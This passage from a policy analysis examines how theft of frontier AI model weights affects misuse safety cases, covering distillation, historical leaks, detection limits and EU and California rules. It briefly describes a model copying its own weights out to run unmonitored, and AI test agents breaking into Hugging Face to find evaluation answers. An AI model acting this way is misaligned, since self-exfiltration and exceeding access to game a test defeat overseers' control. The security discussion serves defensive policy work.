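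Commercial cloud hosts raise the same problem. To cover it, a developer could state for each copy of the model who controls it, which safeguards run on it, and how the developer would find out if the holder changed them. This is harder for a copy on an isolated government network, where the developer may see little of what users do, but that copy would probably be harder for outsiders to steal than one in an ordinary data centre.

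*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August report also considers an AI system that copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there unmonitored. A security claim covers this route only if it includes theft by the model itself.

### Routes for an attacker who can't steal the weights

Even if a developer's security against theft were perfect, each remaining route would still be a separate branch of the attack tree, and different attackers could use different routes.

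| Attacker | Routes still open | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A job at a vendor whose platform lacks classifiers; a leaked exempt key; a distilled model that somebody else has published | The developer can close the first two, but only if it notices them |
| Criminal group | An exempt customer's stolen key or hijacked agent | The customer or developer may notice the unusual use |
| Rival AI company | Distillation | It needs chips and skilled staff, and copies only part of the ability |
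| Hostile state | Resold accounts; distillation by its companies; agents among contractors or cleared users | Vetting, account bans and the limits of distillation |
| Partner with a copy | The copy it already has | Its agreement with the developer |

Unguarded access deserves the most attention in a safety case about novices, because it gives them the original model and takes little skill to use. Anthropic's contractor platforms offered such access until April 2026, so a claim that the company's safeguards stopped novices would have been wrong even if nobody could jailbreak Claude or steal its weights.

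Distillation matters more for rivals and states, which have the staff and chips to use a student model. A developer can make distillation slower and more expensive, but can't fully prevent it while selling useful answers to customers whose identities it can't fully check.

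## What changes once one attacker holds a copy?

A state that steals a model's weights may not intend to help novices make weapons, but novices could still get the model if someone in that state leaks, sells, shares or loses the copy. So when a developer leaves states out of its security target, it also weakens its claim about novices, even though no novice could have stolen the weights from the developer.

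### A copy can't be recalled

After a jailbreak, the developer can still repair its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Models with published weights come with "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses all three options when it publishes a model's weights, because people can copy the weights to private machines that nobody monitors.

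A theft might still be contained at first, while only the thief has the weights. The police might seize a criminal group's machines, or one government might press another to delete its copy. But nobody could be sure that no other copies existed, because a file the size of Kimi K3's fits on a single hard drive. The developer would also have to discover the theft before the weights spread.

A rare theft can matter more than a common jailbreak because a stolen copy lasts longer. Suppose novices have a 30% chance each year of getting a universal jailbreak, which the developer fixes after a month. Each year's risk of a jailbreak then gives them an average of 0.3 months of unguarded access. If they also have a 2% chance each year of getting a stolen copy that stays useful for three years, each year's risk of theft adds an average of 0.72 months (2% of 36). Anthropic argued in 2025 that a jailbreak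 was more likely than theft to cause widespread misuse. Even if that was right, the comparison also has to include how long each kind of access lasts.

### The two parts of q

In the earlier risk estimate, *q* was the chance that novices obtain a stolen copy. It is the product of two chances:

q = (chance of theft) × (chance that the copy then reaches novices)

As an invented example, if the chance of theft is 10% and the chance that a stolen copy then spreads is 20%, *q* is 2%. A copy also counts as reaching novices if its holder sells them the model's answers without sharing the weights.

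Halving either the chance of theft or the chance that a stolen copy spreads to novices halves *q*, but the developer has far more control over theft. Suppose the developer needs *q* to be below one in a thousand. If the chance of spread is 20%, it has to keep the chance of theft below 0.5%. If it accepts a 10% chance of theft, it has to show that fewer than one stolen copy in a hundred would ever reach novices, which would mean predicting how well a foreign intelligence service will guard its copy.

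The chance of spread also depends on who steals the weights. The next table splits the same 10% chance of theft among three hypothetical thieves, assuming at most one theft a year.

| Thief | Chance of theft | Chance of spread to novices | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Criminal group | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Insider who wants to publish the weights | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% |
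| Total | 10% | 20% on average | 2.00% |

The state is the most careful of the three with its copy, but it contributes the most to *q* because it is the most likely to steal one. If the developer counted only the criminal group, because its security target excludes states and insiders, it would put *q* at 0.75%. With the risks from the earlier invented example (1 with safeguards and 50 without), the total would appear to be 1.37 instead of 1.98, and the developer would wrongly pass a threshold of 1.5.

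The longer the thief keeps the copy, the more likely it is to spread to others. If the thief has a 7% chance each year of losing control of it, the chance over three years is about 20%.

### What past leaks show

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that appeared to come from America's National Security Agency. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals across England. Criminals also used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

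The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. So EternalBlue went from the NSA to ordinary criminals and to hackers working for another state, who used it for extortion. The NSA had strong reasons to keep its tools secret and more experience of keeping secrets than almost anyone, but the tools still leaked.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that another hacking group, which other researchers had linked to China, was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the release of EternalBlue. As far as anyone knows, this group didn't publish them, which is some evidence that a state-linked thief will keep what it steals to itself. But the tools got out anyway, because when several groups hold a secret, any one of them can let it out.

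Hacking tools are small and run on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier model needs dozens of specialised chips, so a leaked model would probably reach fewer people at first. But a software update can protect people from a hacking tool, and it can't protect them from a pathogen that somebody made with a model's help. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool, and anyone who had installed the update was safe from it.

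AI models have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of an older Mistral model. That copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer identify the source of a leak but not recover the file.

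Each model's developer had allowed people outside the company to have copies, and neither model was thought dangerous enough to guard closely. A state would surely take more care with a stolen model that could help make weapons. The LLaMA leak is better evidence of how quickly a model can spread, since one person with a copy was enough to make it public within days.

None of these cases provides a figure for the chance of spread, because people mostly hear about the copies that get out. If states had stolen several models and kept them secret, there would be no public record. The cases show that a developer can't assume the chance is close to zero, but 20% is still a guess.

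### Would a state keep the copy to itself?

A state that publishes a stolen model gives its rivals the advantage it just gained. It also reveals the theft, which could provoke retaliation and help the developer block the route the state used. And it endangers its own people if the model can help novices start a pandemic.

In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. Anthropic was describing a model the state trains itself, but a state would have the same motive to hide a stolen one. Anthropic also suggested that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons out of self-interest.

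These reasons make a major state fairly unlikely to publish the model deliberately, but they do less to prevent unintended leaks. To get much use out of the model, the state has to give access to researchers, officers and contractors, any of whom could copy it or talk about it. Other states may also try to steal its copy, which may be stored on less secure machines than the developer's.

A state might also share the copy with its own AI companies. The companies could distil it without facing account bans, using the detailed reasoning that Anthropic hides from customers, and then publish the student model's weights for anyone to use. Publishing the student would reveal less about the theft than publishing the original, since outsiders might think the student was distilled through the API.

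A stolen model is probably less likely to spread from a state than from a criminal group that wants to make money from it. But it could still spread indirectly even if the state doesn't want novices to have it, so a developer can't conclude from the state's motives that the chance of spread is zero.

### How long does a theft matter?

Stolen weights give novices something extra only until they can download an equally capable model for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day from January to late May by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

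"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

In AISI's hacking tests, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The four-month figure is better supported than the seven-month one, because AISI had fewer long simulations and couldn't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled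 to sustain a long plan. AISI tested only two open models in this round and didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

Later estimates vary. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index and found lags of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo when their weights came out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models to nine months. In that case, stopping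 distillation would also make a theft matter for longer.

A short lag greatly lowers the estimate. The invented 2% yearly chance that novices obtain a stolen copy, which came to almost 6% over three years, comes to 0.7% over four months and 1.2% over seven. The short lag also reverses the earlier comparison with jailbreaks. If a stolen copy gives novices an advantage for at most four months, theft adds an average of at most 0.08 months of unguarded access per year, compared with 0.3 months from the jailbreak.

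There are three reasons for a developer not to simply put four months into its safety case:

- The lag has to be for the dangerous ability itself. Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index at its launch, but when UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could take full control of a target through flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. AISI says its hacking results can't be applied to other abilities, so neither they nor a general index can show how long open models will take to catch up in biology.
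- A thief can take a model before its release. If a company uses a model internally for three months and open models match it four months after release, its weights need protection for seven months.
- Developers keep releasing better models. Each one may need protection for only a few months, but the next usually arrives before that time is up. The developer's security therefore has to hold continuously, even though the weights it is protecting change.

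The developer also can't control when the period ends, because an open-weight company might delay its next model or decide not to publish the weights. A safety case that relies on the lag should therefore keep the theft premise until an open model has caught up, and then name that model.

### Why catching up doesn't make the ability safe

Suppose an open model appears that carries the same invented risk of 50 as the developer's model without safeguards. A theft would then add almost no risk, and the developer's API safeguards would make little difference, because novices could download the open model instead. The risk to the public would be 50 whether or not anyone stole the weights. The developer could correctly claim that its own model added little risk, even though the public would be no safer than if all the developer's protections had failed.

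Something like this may already be happening with hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but other evidence also suggests the model is dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

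The hardware obstacle also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the leading models by a year or less. A novice who couldn't run a stolen frontier model might therefore be able to run its equivalent at home a year later.

The lag before open models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. A leak in the first month would have cut that work short. This is a reason to prevent theft even when open models are only a few months behind.

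People disagree about how well defenders can use such time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Both can be right about software, since a fix protects everyone who installs it but many organisations are slow to install it.

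A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software. In its July statement, Anthropic warns that capable models might help people weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. A head start of four to seven months is enough to fix many programs, but not to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has identified yet.

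## What evidence can show that the weights have not been stolen?

A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. This makes it hard to show that a model's weights are still secret. The developer can search where a theft would probably leave traces, but it also has to estimate how many thefts the search would miss.

### The public record of thefts and leaks

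As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model don't contradict this, because each leak began with a copy that the developer had allowed someone to have.

Since then, hackers have reached weights at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. The company suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group used the company's internal credentials. The break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Инк, a Russian business magazine, lists model weights among the data this break-in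 exposed.

Fireworks has not said publicly whose weights these were, or whether the hackers copied any complete model. The company mainly serves open-weight models, so some of the files may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. There is no public sign that a leading closed model was among them.

Other incidents can look like weight thefts in the news but belong in different categories.

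| What happened | Example | Did outsiders get weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a permitted copy passed it on | LLaMA, 2023; Mistral, 2024 | Yes |
| Hackers reached a host's model files | Fireworks, October 2026 | Possibly, including incomplete models |
| Hackers got in but apparently missed the weights | OpenAI's staff messaging system, early 2023 | No sign of it |
| Intruders took datasets and credentials | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not reported |
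| An employee took other AI secrets | Google, 2022 to 2023 | No sign of it |
| Thieves ran models through stolen accounts | Customers of several hosting platforms, autumn 2026 | No |

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents from an OpenAI test, looking for answers to a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, but the company had not yet finished its assessment.

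Stolen accounts are easier to notice than stolen weights because the account's owner eventually sees the bill. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a company whose key for using AI models leaked through a hosting platform. Someone tested the key within 30 minutes, and four days later thieves used it to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Someone who runs stolen weights on rented machines pays for the machines themselves, so the developer never sees a bill.

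Companies can also know about a breach long before the public does. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 that a hacker had read internal discussions of its technology, but the public learned of this only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Unless a law requires disclosure, a developer could keep a theft of its weights secret too. A lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence against theft than a lack of reports from a developer that has promised to disclose any theft.

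### Traces inside the developer's systems

Access logs record who opened which files, when, and from which machine. They are most useful for detecting theft by someone whose job doesn't involve the weights, because any access by that person is suspicious.

Logs are much less useful when a thief looks like an ordinary user. Uber says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that its alerts never went off (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). In a similar case at Google, American prosecutors say that an engineer uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google already had records of the uploads but found them only around the end of 2023, when it searched the engineer's past activity after learning that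 he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

Sometimes the records that could show a theft no longer exist. In 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email. Microsoft couldn't establish how they got the key, partly because it hadn't kept logs for long enough. It learned of the theft only because the hackers used the key on systems that a customer was watching. A developer might not get a similar warning about stolen weights, because the thief can use them without touching the developer's systems again.

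Even a logged attack may go unnoticed. Picus Security, a company that sells attack simulations, reported in 2025 that its customers' systems logged 54% of simulated attacks but raised an alert for only 14%. A frontier laboratory should do better than these customers. A real theft also takes several steps, each of which could raise an alert. If there were five steps, each with an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be about 53%. But a skilled attacker chooses steps that are unlikely to raise alerts, so the true chance could be much lower.

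Limits on outgoing data can provide better evidence than logs because they cap how much data can leave in a given time. For example, if the only connection out of the protected area were limited to one megabit per second, copying out Kimi K3's weights would take 144 days. A complete, full-size copy couldn't have left through that connection in a month, even if a thief evaded every alarm.

This argument assumes that nobody made an exception to the limit or carried a drive out of the building, and that there is no second copy at a host with a faster connection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes weights easier to take, so a calculation based on the full file size is too optimistic. The argument is also weaker for a popular service, which would need a faster connection. Outsiders can't make this calculation for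 Anthropic's models, because the company called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and its controls still had exceptions.

A developer can also set a trap with decoy weights, a fake file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to copy it is a strong sign of a thief. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in California, used a decoy to catch a hacker who was selling secrets to the Soviet KGB. He filled a directory with invented documents about missile defence, and the hacker stayed connected long enough for investigators to trace him to West Germany. But Stoll already knew that he had an intruder and what the intruder was looking for, while a developer has to place its decoys without knowing either.

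Decoys are weakest against insiders, who may know which file is real. They also miss a thief who goes straight to the machines running the model. Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for "laying traps for potential attackers" but did not describe the traps. Publishing the details would be unwise, but a developer could safely report how often hired testers fell for its traps. No leading AI developer appears to have published such a figure.

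### Signs of a stolen copy elsewhere

Many organisations learn about a break-in from somebody else. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that 57% of the organisations whose break-ins it investigated in 2024 first heard about the break-in from an outside source. Threat intelligence is the work of looking outside the organisation for signs of a break-in, for example by watching criminal markets or tracking hackers' servers.

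AI companies have had several warnings of this kind. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing a key. Infobae reports that after the security firm Wiz alerted the hosting company Northflank, Northflank told customers to assume that hackers had taken all the passwords and keys stored in their configurations. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that researchers caught attackers who had been stealing prompts from three hosting companies for months.

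Criminals who want to sell stolen weights have to advertise them, so threat intelligence has a reasonable chance of finding the offer. A state that keeps the weights for its own laboratories doesn't have to tell anyone. Its rivals' intelligence agencies might still find out, but they might not warn the developer if that would expose a source.

If someone offers a stolen model as a service, the developer can test it for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's answers that identifies it. The developer can create a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret question, or can look for one by comparing many ordinary answers from the service with answers from the original. The Mistral leak suggests that even informal comparison can work. Within days of the model appearing online, people had noticed that it resembled Mistral's, and the company's chief executive confirmed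 the leak.

Published detection rates for such comparisons come from a different task, checking whether companies serve the models they advertise. Gao, Liang and Guestrin reported in 2024 that their statistical test typically detected altered models about 77% of the time, with an average of ten answers to each question. The test detects differences from the original, so a thief could retrain a stolen model to make it look like a different one. To catch such thieves, developers need fingerprints that survive retraining.

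A matching fingerprint doesn't prove theft either. If a service secretly passes requests to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot's did, a test could find Claude's fingerprint even though nobody had taken the weights. A student model trained on Claude's answers, without access to its weights, might also pick up parts of the fingerprint. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that could have made this kind of copying cheaper.

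The most serious weakness of fingerprints is that someone has to be able to query the model. The developer will not be able to query a copy that a state runs on a closed military network.

### What outside investigators can add

In a compromise assessment, investigators search a company's systems for signs of current or past intruders. The design audit and simulated attacks that Anthropic has disclosed examine its defences instead, so they don't show whether a real thief has already got past them.

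Investigators can find much that a company missed, as the Fireworks case shows. In one bulletin about the first break-in, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or customers' queries, according to Infobae. The company hired Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to investigate. On 9 November, 34 days after discovering the break-in, Fireworks announced that the intrusion had affected datasets and incomplete models.

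Инк reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on the same day as the second break-in, but the company needed two weeks to learn what the intruder had taken. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives the later dates. On 2 November, Fireworks told partners about the unauthorised access, which was first thought to involve only synthetic test data. Four days later, it warned Notion, a software company, that real customer records might have leaked. The list of stolen data was final on 8 November.

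Investigators can also miss an intruder, and finding one can give them false confidence that there are no others. In March 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, found hackers in its network. It watched them for two months and then expelled them. But other hackers had got in that May, just before the expulsion, and they stayed until April 2015. By then they had taken records from background checks on about 21.5 million people.

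The developer usually decides which systems investigators examine. If cloud hosts also hold copies of the weights, an investigation that finds no sign of theft on the developer's own network covers only some of the copies.

### How long the best attackers go unnoticed

A few weeks without signs of an intruder would be fairly reassuring if the only concern were a typical break-in, because half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024 were discovered within 11 days. But many of those intruders were criminals, some of whom revealed themselves by demanding a ransom. Spies have often stayed hidden far longer.

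| Target | State blamed | Intruders inside from | Discovery | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starwood hotels | China | July 2014 | September 2018 | About 4 years | An alert about an unusual database query |
| US Office of Personnel Management | China | May 2014 | April 2015 | 11 months | Staff noticed traffic to a suspicious web address |
| SolarWinds, a software maker | Russia | September 2019 or earlier | December 2020 | At least 15 months | A customer, the security firm FireEye, was investigating its own break-in |
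| Microsoft's email service | China | May 2023 | June 2023 | About a month | The State Department noticed unusual access in logs that cost extra |

The SolarWinds hackers hid their code in updates that up to 18,000 customers installed. Those customers included large companies and government agencies with professional security teams, yet no one identified the code for more than eight months. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese group had kept access to some infrastructure operators for at least five years.

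These four operations are not a fair sample, because the table can include only intrusions that somebody discovered. If a state stole something in 2019 and nobody has noticed, the table omits that theft, even though it has stayed hidden longer than any of the operations listed. Intrusions therefore probably tend to stay hidden longer than these four did. National security experts made much the same point when they told RAND that most advanced state attacks never become public.

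A developer also has less time to detect a theft than these examples suggest. Copying a file takes hours or days if the connection is fast enough, and the thief can then leave. The hotel hackers had to stay in the network to keep collecting new reservations, so the company had four years to catch them.

### Working out what silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a quiet period should change an estimate. Let *p* be the chance of a theft before anyone looks for traces, and *d* the chance that the search would detect a theft if there had been one. If there are no false alarms, the chance of a theft after the search finds nothing is

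P(theft | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and the search missed it. The denominator is the total chance that the search finds nothing, either because it missed a theft or because there was no theft. The numbers below are invented.

| Possible thief | Chance of theft before the search | Chance of detecting a theft | Chance of silence | Chance of theft after silence |
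|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 5% | 60% | 97% | 2.1% |
| Capable states | 30% | 10% | 97% | 27.8% |

Finding no sign of theft cuts the estimated chance that criminal groups have stolen the weights by more than half, but it barely changes the estimate for capable states. The developer had a 97% chance of finding nothing in both cases, so a clean search can look equally reassuring even though it is much weaker evidence against theft by a capable state.

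A search that finds no sign of theft also makes it more likely that any theft that did happen was by a state. Suppose both rows apply to one model and at most one theft has happened. States account for about 86% of the total chance of theft before the search and about 93% after it, because the search would have caught many of the criminals.

In the earlier example where a stolen copy had a 20% chance of spreading, the developer needed to keep the chance of theft below 0.5%. If the developer's initial estimate of that chance was 5%, finding no sign of theft would lower it enough only if the search detected at least 90.5% of thefts. If the initial estimate was 30%, the search would have to detect 98.8%. Nobody has published evidence of such a detection rate for weight theft, and the record of state intrusions makes it implausible for the strongest attackers.

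A developer could measure *d* for weaker attackers. It could hire testers with the skills and budget of a criminal group, have them try to copy a dummy file 20 times, and count how often its staff noticed. If they noticed 12 attempts, the best estimate would be 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The developer can't run an equivalent test for states, because a hired team can't reproduce a state's secret tools or its agents among the staff, so it has to guess *d* and should guess low.

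Real monitoring produces false alarms, so staff have to decide which alerts to dismiss. If they wrongly dismiss an alert caused by a real theft, the result looks the same as if there had been no alert. The testers should therefore count an attempt as detected only if somebody recognised it as a theft.

The value of *d* also depends on when the theft happened. Signs of a theft, such as an offer on a criminal market, take time to appear, so a search today is less likely to detect a theft from last week than one from a year ago. A single detection rate for the whole period does not account for this difference.

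### What a "not stolen" claim can say

A developer can't honestly state without qualification that nobody has stolen its weights. It can make a narrower claim, such as this invented one:

> On 1 December 2026, outside investigators finished examining every system that holds Model A's weights, including those at two cloud hosts. They found no sign that a criminal group, or an employee without access to the weights, had copied them before 1 September. The claim doesn't cover state operations or staff who can request access. It expires on 1 March 2027, or sooner if a listed event occurs.

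The claim is limited to specific attackers because the same search detects theft by some attackers much better than theft by others. Ideally, the developer would also report the detection rate it measured for each group. The safety case still needs an estimate of the probability that the states left out of the claim have stolen the weights, and finding no sign of theft should hardly lower that estimate.

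There are two dates because signs of a theft take time to appear. The three-month gap between them is a judgement, and would be far too short to reveal a theft by attackers who can hide for years. Fireworks' changing account is a good reason to treat any statement made in the first weeks after a break-in as provisional.

The claim also includes who checked, because a developer has a commercial reason not to find a theft. A finding from investigators who can choose which systems to examine is therefore more convincing than one from the developer's own staff. The claim is stronger still if the investigators can publish their conclusion without the developer's approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

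The assessment needs an expiry date because thieves could take the weights on any later day. Suppose the chance of theft is 10% a year and an assessment proves that nobody has stolen the weights so far. Three months later, there is a 2.6% chance that somebody has. If the developer needs the chance to be below 0.5%, the assessment is valid for only about 17 days. Repeated searches can't make up for weak security unless they are very frequent and very good.

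The claim that the weights have not been stolen should end immediately after events such as a confirmed break-in on any system that holds the weights, a gap in the logs, a period when the limit on outgoing data was off, or a fingerprint match that the developer can't explain. It should also end if the weights are moved to a new host, because the investigators never examined that host's systems.

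## What do laws require about security and misuse together?

Neither the European Union's code of practice for AI models nor California's law expressly requires a developer's weight security and its claims about misuse to cover the same attackers. The European code comes closest, because a developer that signs it has to count the risk from theft when deciding whether a model is safe enough. American state laws let developers choose which attackers to stop, but ban misleading statements about the risk that remains. The rules also differ on reporting. The European code gives a developer five days to report a theft of its weights after discovering it, while California's law may not require a report unless somebody gets hurt.

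### The European Union's AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect public health, safety or society as a whole. Among other duties, the text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

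Misuse falls under the first duty and weight security under the third, but the duties overlap because someone who runs a stolen copy is also using the model. So a developer that studied only the misuse of its own service would leave out part of the systemic risk. The article doesn't name attackers for either duty or define "adequate". Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these duties, developers should also keep assessing the risks after release.

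The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August it asked developers for information about their security practices. These powers are most useful before a theft, since withdrawing a model from the market doesn't affect a thief's copy.

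### What the European code adds

Developers can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55. The chapter is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but it is much more specific than the Act.

Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop. The goal must include at least these groups:

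- **Outsiders who don't work for a state.** The Code defines their operations as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target.
- **Insiders.** These are people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. The examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and corporate spies who have infiltrated the company. Accidental leaks and models that copy their own weights also count.
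- **"Other expected threat actors".** The Code doesn't define this group.

The first definition is nearly identical to RAND's description of an OC3 criminal group, with euros in place of dollars. Security that stopped the first two groups would therefore be close to SL3. But the Code doesn't require any RAND security level, and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its security with.

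A signatory's security goal has to cover states only if they are "expected threat actors". The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that no state is likely to try to steal it. But a signatory must also implement security that meets its goal, and Anthropic reportedly believes that no frontier developer can keep out the most capable states. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to read "expected" narrowly. The Code reduces this incentive slightly by letting them introduce the required measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

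The rule on insiders is clearer. Anthropic's ASL-3 target leaves out every employee who can request access to the systems that handle the weights. The Code requires a signatory's Security Goal to cover insiders of this kind, so a signatory couldn't use the same exclusion there. Anthropic's public wording doesn't prove a breach, because a company might report a broader goal to the Commission than the target it publishes. The Code also defines insiders by their access rather than their employer, so it probably includes a cloud host's technician who can reach the weights.

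A developer considers security and misuse together when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin in case attackers get around or switch off safeguards. The security commitment applies the same test, requiring enough protection that the risks from "unauthorised access, and/or model theft are acceptable".

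A developer that leaves an attacker out of its Security Goal must therefore still include that attacker in its risk assessment. If it doesn't expect to stop states, for example, it still has to consider how likely a state is to steal the model and what might follow. The Code lists both theft and the removal of guardrails among the possible sources of risk. It also requires a developer's tests to draw out a model's capabilities as skillfully as the misusers in its risk scenarios could. If a scenario includes a state that retrains a stolen copy, testing an unmodified model with a few prompts would not be enough.

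Signatories already have to produce much of the evidence for a combined estimate. Before releasing a model, each must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk with all protections in place to the risk when testers get everything they can out of the model. These are close to *R(safeguarded)* and *R(unsafeguarded)* in the earlier formula. The report must also explain how the security meets its goal and list foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Theft would be an obvious one to list. The Code doesn't expressly require a figure for *q*, the chance that novices obtain a stolen copy, and it accepts risk ratings in words.

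The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It could therefore see caveats like those Anthropic removed from its published description of its controls. The public may see only a summary.

The security commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, which could leave a gap. The exemption makes sense if the open model is better at everything dangerous, because a thief would then gain little. But the Code doesn't specify whether to compare overall ability or each dangerous ability separately, and these can differ. Kimi K3, for example, ranks high overall but did poorly on browser hacking. A closed model could be weaker than Kimi K3 overall but much better at hacking, and its weights would still be worth protecting.

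### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it stops "internal or external parties" from changing or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

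This wording covers both insiders and outsiders but doesn't set a level of security. A developer can apparently comply by describing good protection against criminals and admitting that it can't stop states. "Unreleased" is slightly ambiguous, but it presumably includes the weights of a closed model that customers use through an API, since the developer has released access but not the weights.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law connects security to misuse more closely than its rules for frameworks do. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Storing weights where a thief can reach them could create this risk even if the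 developer never released the model. The definition excludes information that people can get from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The risk therefore still counts under California's definition when a more capable open-weight model is available, although such a model could end the security commitment in the European code.

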